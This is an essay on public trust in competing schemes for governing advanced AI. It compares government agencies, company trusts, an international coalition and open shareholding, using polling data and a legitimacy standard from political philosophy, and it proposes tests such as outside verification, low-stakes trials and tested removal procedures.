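In 1946, the American scientists who opposed Army control of atomic energy asked Congress for a civilian commission, which was still part of the government. People who distrust AI companies today also tend to ask for a law, an agency or a government takeover, and hardly anyone asks for a better-designed trust or wider shareholding. This is a practical problem for anyone who prefers those schemes, because even a sound one needs staff, investors, voters and foreign governments to believe in it.

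### Good reasons and mere habit

An elected government has a mandate, courts that can rule against it, and a known way to remove its leaders. People have seen all of these work. Anthropic took its own government to court in 2026 and won one of its two cases. British voters voted out their government on 4 July 2024, and a new prime minister took office the next day.

People would have to trust a new scheme before it has done anything comparable. Forethought points out that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for controlling political power, whereas democracy is the best approach anyone has tried.

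The people who propose a new scheme also often stand to gain from it. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. In the survey, 43% said the proposals mainly served the companies, and only 9% said they mainly protected the public. This suspicion is unfair to MacAskill and Bostrom, philosophers whose plans give them no role. But the governments and investors who would have to adopt those plans could gain a great deal.

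Some of the preference for government is only habit. One way to find out how much is to imagine that an independent trust had overseen dangerous technologies for fifty years, that its trustees had always left on time, and that somebody now proposed giving the job to the president. People who would resist that change too are probably just attached to whatever exists, while those who would welcome it should be able to explain what a president does better. Bostrom and another philosopher, Toby Ord, proposed a more general version of this test in 2006. An unelected committee at the Bank of England now sets British interest rates without much protest, which suggests that habits can change.

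People have good reason to prefer government today, partly because of the record of elections and courts. But that record comes from a time when rulers needed soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. It is weak evidence about a president whose AI systems never refuse, and a government in that position would be nearly as untested as a company. A government that took control of a very powerful system would therefore have to earn trust again.

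### Whom people trust

Survey answers depend heavily on the options pollsters offer. Fox News asked American voters about responsibility for AI in two different ways, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). Verasight let people choose the government, the companies, or say they were unsure. Navigator Research let people pick three bodies from a list in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

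| Poll | Respondents (all in the US) | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balara | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 December 2025 | Who should oversee AI? | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11% |
| Balara | 1,002 registered voters, 15–18 May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility? | Tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, state governments 39% |
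| Verasight | 1,690 adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes? | Government 49%, AI companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Navigator Research | Americans, October 2026 | Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none of those listed 17% |

In the December poll, 61% chose one of three government options, but their support was split, so the tech industry came first. When Verasight offered a single government option, it beat the companies by more than three to one. In Navigator's list, experts from outside both government and the industry ranked first. So Americans mostly prefer government to the companies, but many would rather have neither.

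These opinions are also not very firm. In its poll, conducted within a week of the June order against Anthropic, Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether the company's model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation.

Many of the people who want the government to act doubt that it will do so well. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). A person can hold both views, just as a tenant may think the housing court is slow and careless and still not want the landlord to decide the case.

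People's trust in government also depends partly on whether their own party is running it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, and the share of doubters fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats.

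Companies have lost public trust too. In June 2026, 52% of 1,002 registered voters called Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% said the reverse, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019, 58% had feared the government more. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) also found that distrust of Big Tech crosses party lines.

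People in other countries often trust their own governments more. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% of adults across 25 countries trust their own country to regulate the use of AI, from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. In most of these countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting. According to IT-Online, the survey covered 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, plus two separate American samples.

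The survey also asked about foreign regulators. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53% trust the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The EU result is encouraging for supporters of a coalition, because it shows that people can trust a body made up of many governments about as much as their own. The American figure is a concern for them, since the United States would hold 52% of the votes in MacAskill's plan.

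### Support for rules and support for ownership

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Navigator found that 66% did and 12% wanted less, with majorities of both parties in favour of more. Verasight found that 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of a system that poses a risk, and 89% supported independent review before release. According to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Elsewhere, a spring 2024 survey described in Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* found that majorities in all 11 countries favoured an independent authority for generative AI.

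Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) offers some evidence that this support survives the arguments against regulation. Its pollsters took their questions on AI and other subjects from earlier surveys in which people had read a briefing and weighed arguments on both sides. But the pollsters picked questions that had already won support from both parties, which partly explains the broad agreement they found.

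Support for public ownership changes far more with the wording:

- In August 2025, 23% of American voters thought it appropriate for the government to take significant ownership of a private company, according to Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025).
- In the same month, The Washington Times (2025) reported that 62% of Americans thought the government should have a stake in companies that matter to national security and receive taxpayers' money.
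- In June 2026, Verasight described a bill that would make AI companies transfer half their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Support was 64% among the 841 people who heard that Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and 69% among the 849 who heard only that "a Senator" had. By a rough calculation from the poll's margin of error, a gap of that size could be chance.

People seem to like "public" ownership much more than government ownership, even though officials would probably run the fund. Verasight did not tell respondents who would vote the shares, and none of these polls asked whether the state should run an AI developer. The polls show that a public stake in AI profits could be popular, but they are poor evidence of support for nationalisation.

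### A standard for institutions without a record

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, asked how people should judge new international bodies in their 2006 article *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. They had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for billions of people who never voted for them. Approval by states seemed too weak a test to them, because many governments do not represent their people. Global democracy seemed too demanding, because no worldwide electorate exists. They proposed a standard in between, which asks roughly whether:

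1. democratic states continue to consent to the institution;
2. it avoids persistent violations of basic human rights;
3. it provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better;
4. it follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals;
5. it gives outsiders the information they need to judge all this, and lets them challenge its goals and the ways it answers for its conduct.

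Buchanan and Keohane accept institutions that are not fully just, because people who refused to support anything imperfect would lose institutions that do a lot of good. The third condition also helps new schemes, because critics have to compare them with existing governments. For example, a company trust looks better when compared with a Congress that has passed no law on the matter than with an ideal parliament.

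MacAskill's coalition would start well by this standard, since nine democracies would have agreed to it. But consent means little unless a member can withdraw it, and his draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. A state that left an AGI project might also face a superintelligence controlled by its former partners, whereas a state that leaves the World Trade Organization loses some trade. Anthropic would have some trouble with the fourth condition because it dropped its pledge to pause, and with the fifth if it kept its trust's agreement secret, though Buchanan and Keohane were not discussing companies.

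### Judging a system that outsiders do not understand

All of this assumes that outsiders can judge. Rost argues that theories of legitimate government depend on an unstated assumption that the rulers and the ruled have roughly comparable minds. John Rawls wanted governments to justify the use of power with reasons that citizens can follow. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano wants institutions to treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. If nobody can follow a system's reasoning, neither condition can be met. Safeguards that are normally independent would also fail together, because audits, appeals and shutdown decisions all require somebody who understands what the system is doing.

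Rost's argument is about an AI with authority over people. When people control the AI, the public can judge them without understanding the system. Passengers know little about jet engines, but they can find out whether crash investigators work for the airline and whether the airline grounded the planes those investigators condemned. Voters could similarly check who appointed an AI company's inspectors and whether the company obeyed them. Navigator's respondents seem to prefer something like this, since they trusted independent experts most.

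This reply only works while the experts can understand the systems they inspect. If inspectors had to rely on the company's own AI to explain its newest model, they would be trusting the thing they were supposed to inspect. A holder with a very persuasive AI could also convince people it had a right to rule that it hadn't earned, and high approval in surveys would then prove very little. People therefore have to test a scheme while they can still judge it.

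### How a new scheme could earn trust

A scheme becomes more credible if each side would accept its rules before knowing who will hold power. Anthropic's founders could ask whether they would want Elon Musk to have the same special share. A Republican who wants a powerful AI agency could imagine a Democrat appointing its head, and vice versa. Pollsters could measure this by telling half their respondents that the next president will be a Democrat and the other half that it will be a Republican. If each party's support barely differed between the two groups, the rules would probably survive an election. Legislators could get a similar effect by passing a law that takes effect after the next presidential election, though for AI that might be too late. The method is weakest when everyone already knows who will hold power, as with the American majority in the coalition.

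Outside verification persuades doubters only if they trust the inspector. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. An opposition party would have more reason to believe an auditor it had helped choose, and Canada would learn more from a Canadian inspector inside the data centre than from an American summary. Even a good inspector can check only what they are shown or manage to find, so a clean report is weaker evidence than it sounds.

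Small trials would give a new scheme some track record. A developer might let an outside trustee delay a minor product, then a model worth a month's revenue. But a perfect record can mislead. A handover procedure that fails one time in seven would still pass 20 trials in a row about one time in 20. Someone who plans to seize power later also has a strong reason to behave well during the trials, which is much harder to correct for. Trials reveal missing keys and badly written contracts better than they reveal bad intentions.

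A costly commitment can be evidence of good intentions if a dishonest party would find it too expensive to make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer must deposit $10 billion to get a licence worth $3 billion, and loses the deposit if it hides a model from inspectors. An honest developer with a 2% chance of losing the deposit by mistake expects to lose $0.2 billion, so it accepts. A dishonest developer with a 60% chance of getting caught expects to lose $6 billion, so it refuses unless hiding the model would bring in more than $3 billion on top of the licence's value. No deposit is large enough if the hidden model could dominate the economy.

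It also matters what people give up when they make a commitment. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their stock, which would sacrifice a lot of money but leave them in control. That offers little reassurance to someone who fears their power rather than their wealth. An expiry date on the founders' share of control would address that fear more directly.

People also have good reason to trust a removal procedure that somebody has used. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but nobody knew how weak that right was in practice until the board tried to use it. A new institution could test its procedure without sacking anyone, by drawing lots each year to decide which director must leave. Keys, passwords and authority would then regularly pass to a stranger. The board would lose some experience, but the practice would show whether those who leave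 actually lose control.

### What an outsider can check

The table shows how four schemes do on these tests, with Anthropic's trust as the example of a company trust. The agency is a proposed American regulator that could block dangerous models.

| | Company trust | National agency | 52% coalition | Open shareholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules acceptable before knowing who holds power** | Doubtful, since the founders wrote them for themselves | Possibly, since either party might appoint its head | Doubtful, since the US knows it will lead | Partly, since anyone can buy but the rich can buy more |
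| **Outside verification today** | Share classes are public; the trust's agreement was unpublished in early October | Laws and court rulings are public; secret programmes are not | Only a draft treaty to read | Accounts and voting rights are public; unreleased models are not |
| **Trials at low stakes** | No public case of the trustees blocking a release | Regulators already block unsafe drugs and aircraft | None for AI; Intelsat is a distant precedent | Stock markets have long practice, but not with political power |
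| **Costly commitment** | Founders' pledges cost them money, not votes | Legislators can bind an agency, then change the law | None yet | Investors risk their money; founders can keep control |
| **Removal procedure in use** | No publicly known removal of a director | Voters have removed presidents | None | Shareholders have removed directors elsewhere; at Anthropic they cannot outvote the founders |
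| **What people must take on trust** | That trustees will act and staff will follow them | That a president will not misuse the agency or ignore its findings | That the US will obey when outvoted | That holders of the strongest shares, and the host state, will keep their promises |

The national agency does best, mainly because people can judge it by the record of the government it belongs to. An outsider can read the law that governs an agency, see the agency lose in court, and vote against the president who appoints its head. But nobody can yet check how an American agency would behave with authority over advanced AI, and the Pew results suggest that many supporters of the losing party might stop trusting it after a change of president. A board with members from both parties and fixed terms could reduce that problem if presidents respected the terms.

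Anthropic could improve its standing in this comparison fastest, because it can publish documents and invite inspectors without anyone's permission. Its trustees could also report each time they advised against a release and what the executives did next. Outsiders would learn more from one blocked launch that cost the company a few hundred million dollars than from more pledges.

With open shareholding, shareholders can check their ownership fairly easily, but not their influence. A Brazilian with one share can find out exactly how many votes she has, but she cannot see the unreleased models those votes are supposed to govern. Companies could let ordinary shareholders elect a director with access to those models, and publish how often the board overruled that director.

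Because the coalition doesn't exist, it has the most to prove. Its likely members could start by running a joint laboratory for testing models under the voting rules they intend to use later. If the United States lost a vote there on which model to test and accepted the result, its allies would have some evidence that it might accept a more important defeat.

Publishing documents takes days and appointing inspectors perhaps months, but building a record of handovers and lost votes takes years. If an intelligence explosion arrived before new schemes had such a record, people would have to choose between them mostly from written plans, and government would have a large advantage simply because it started earlier.
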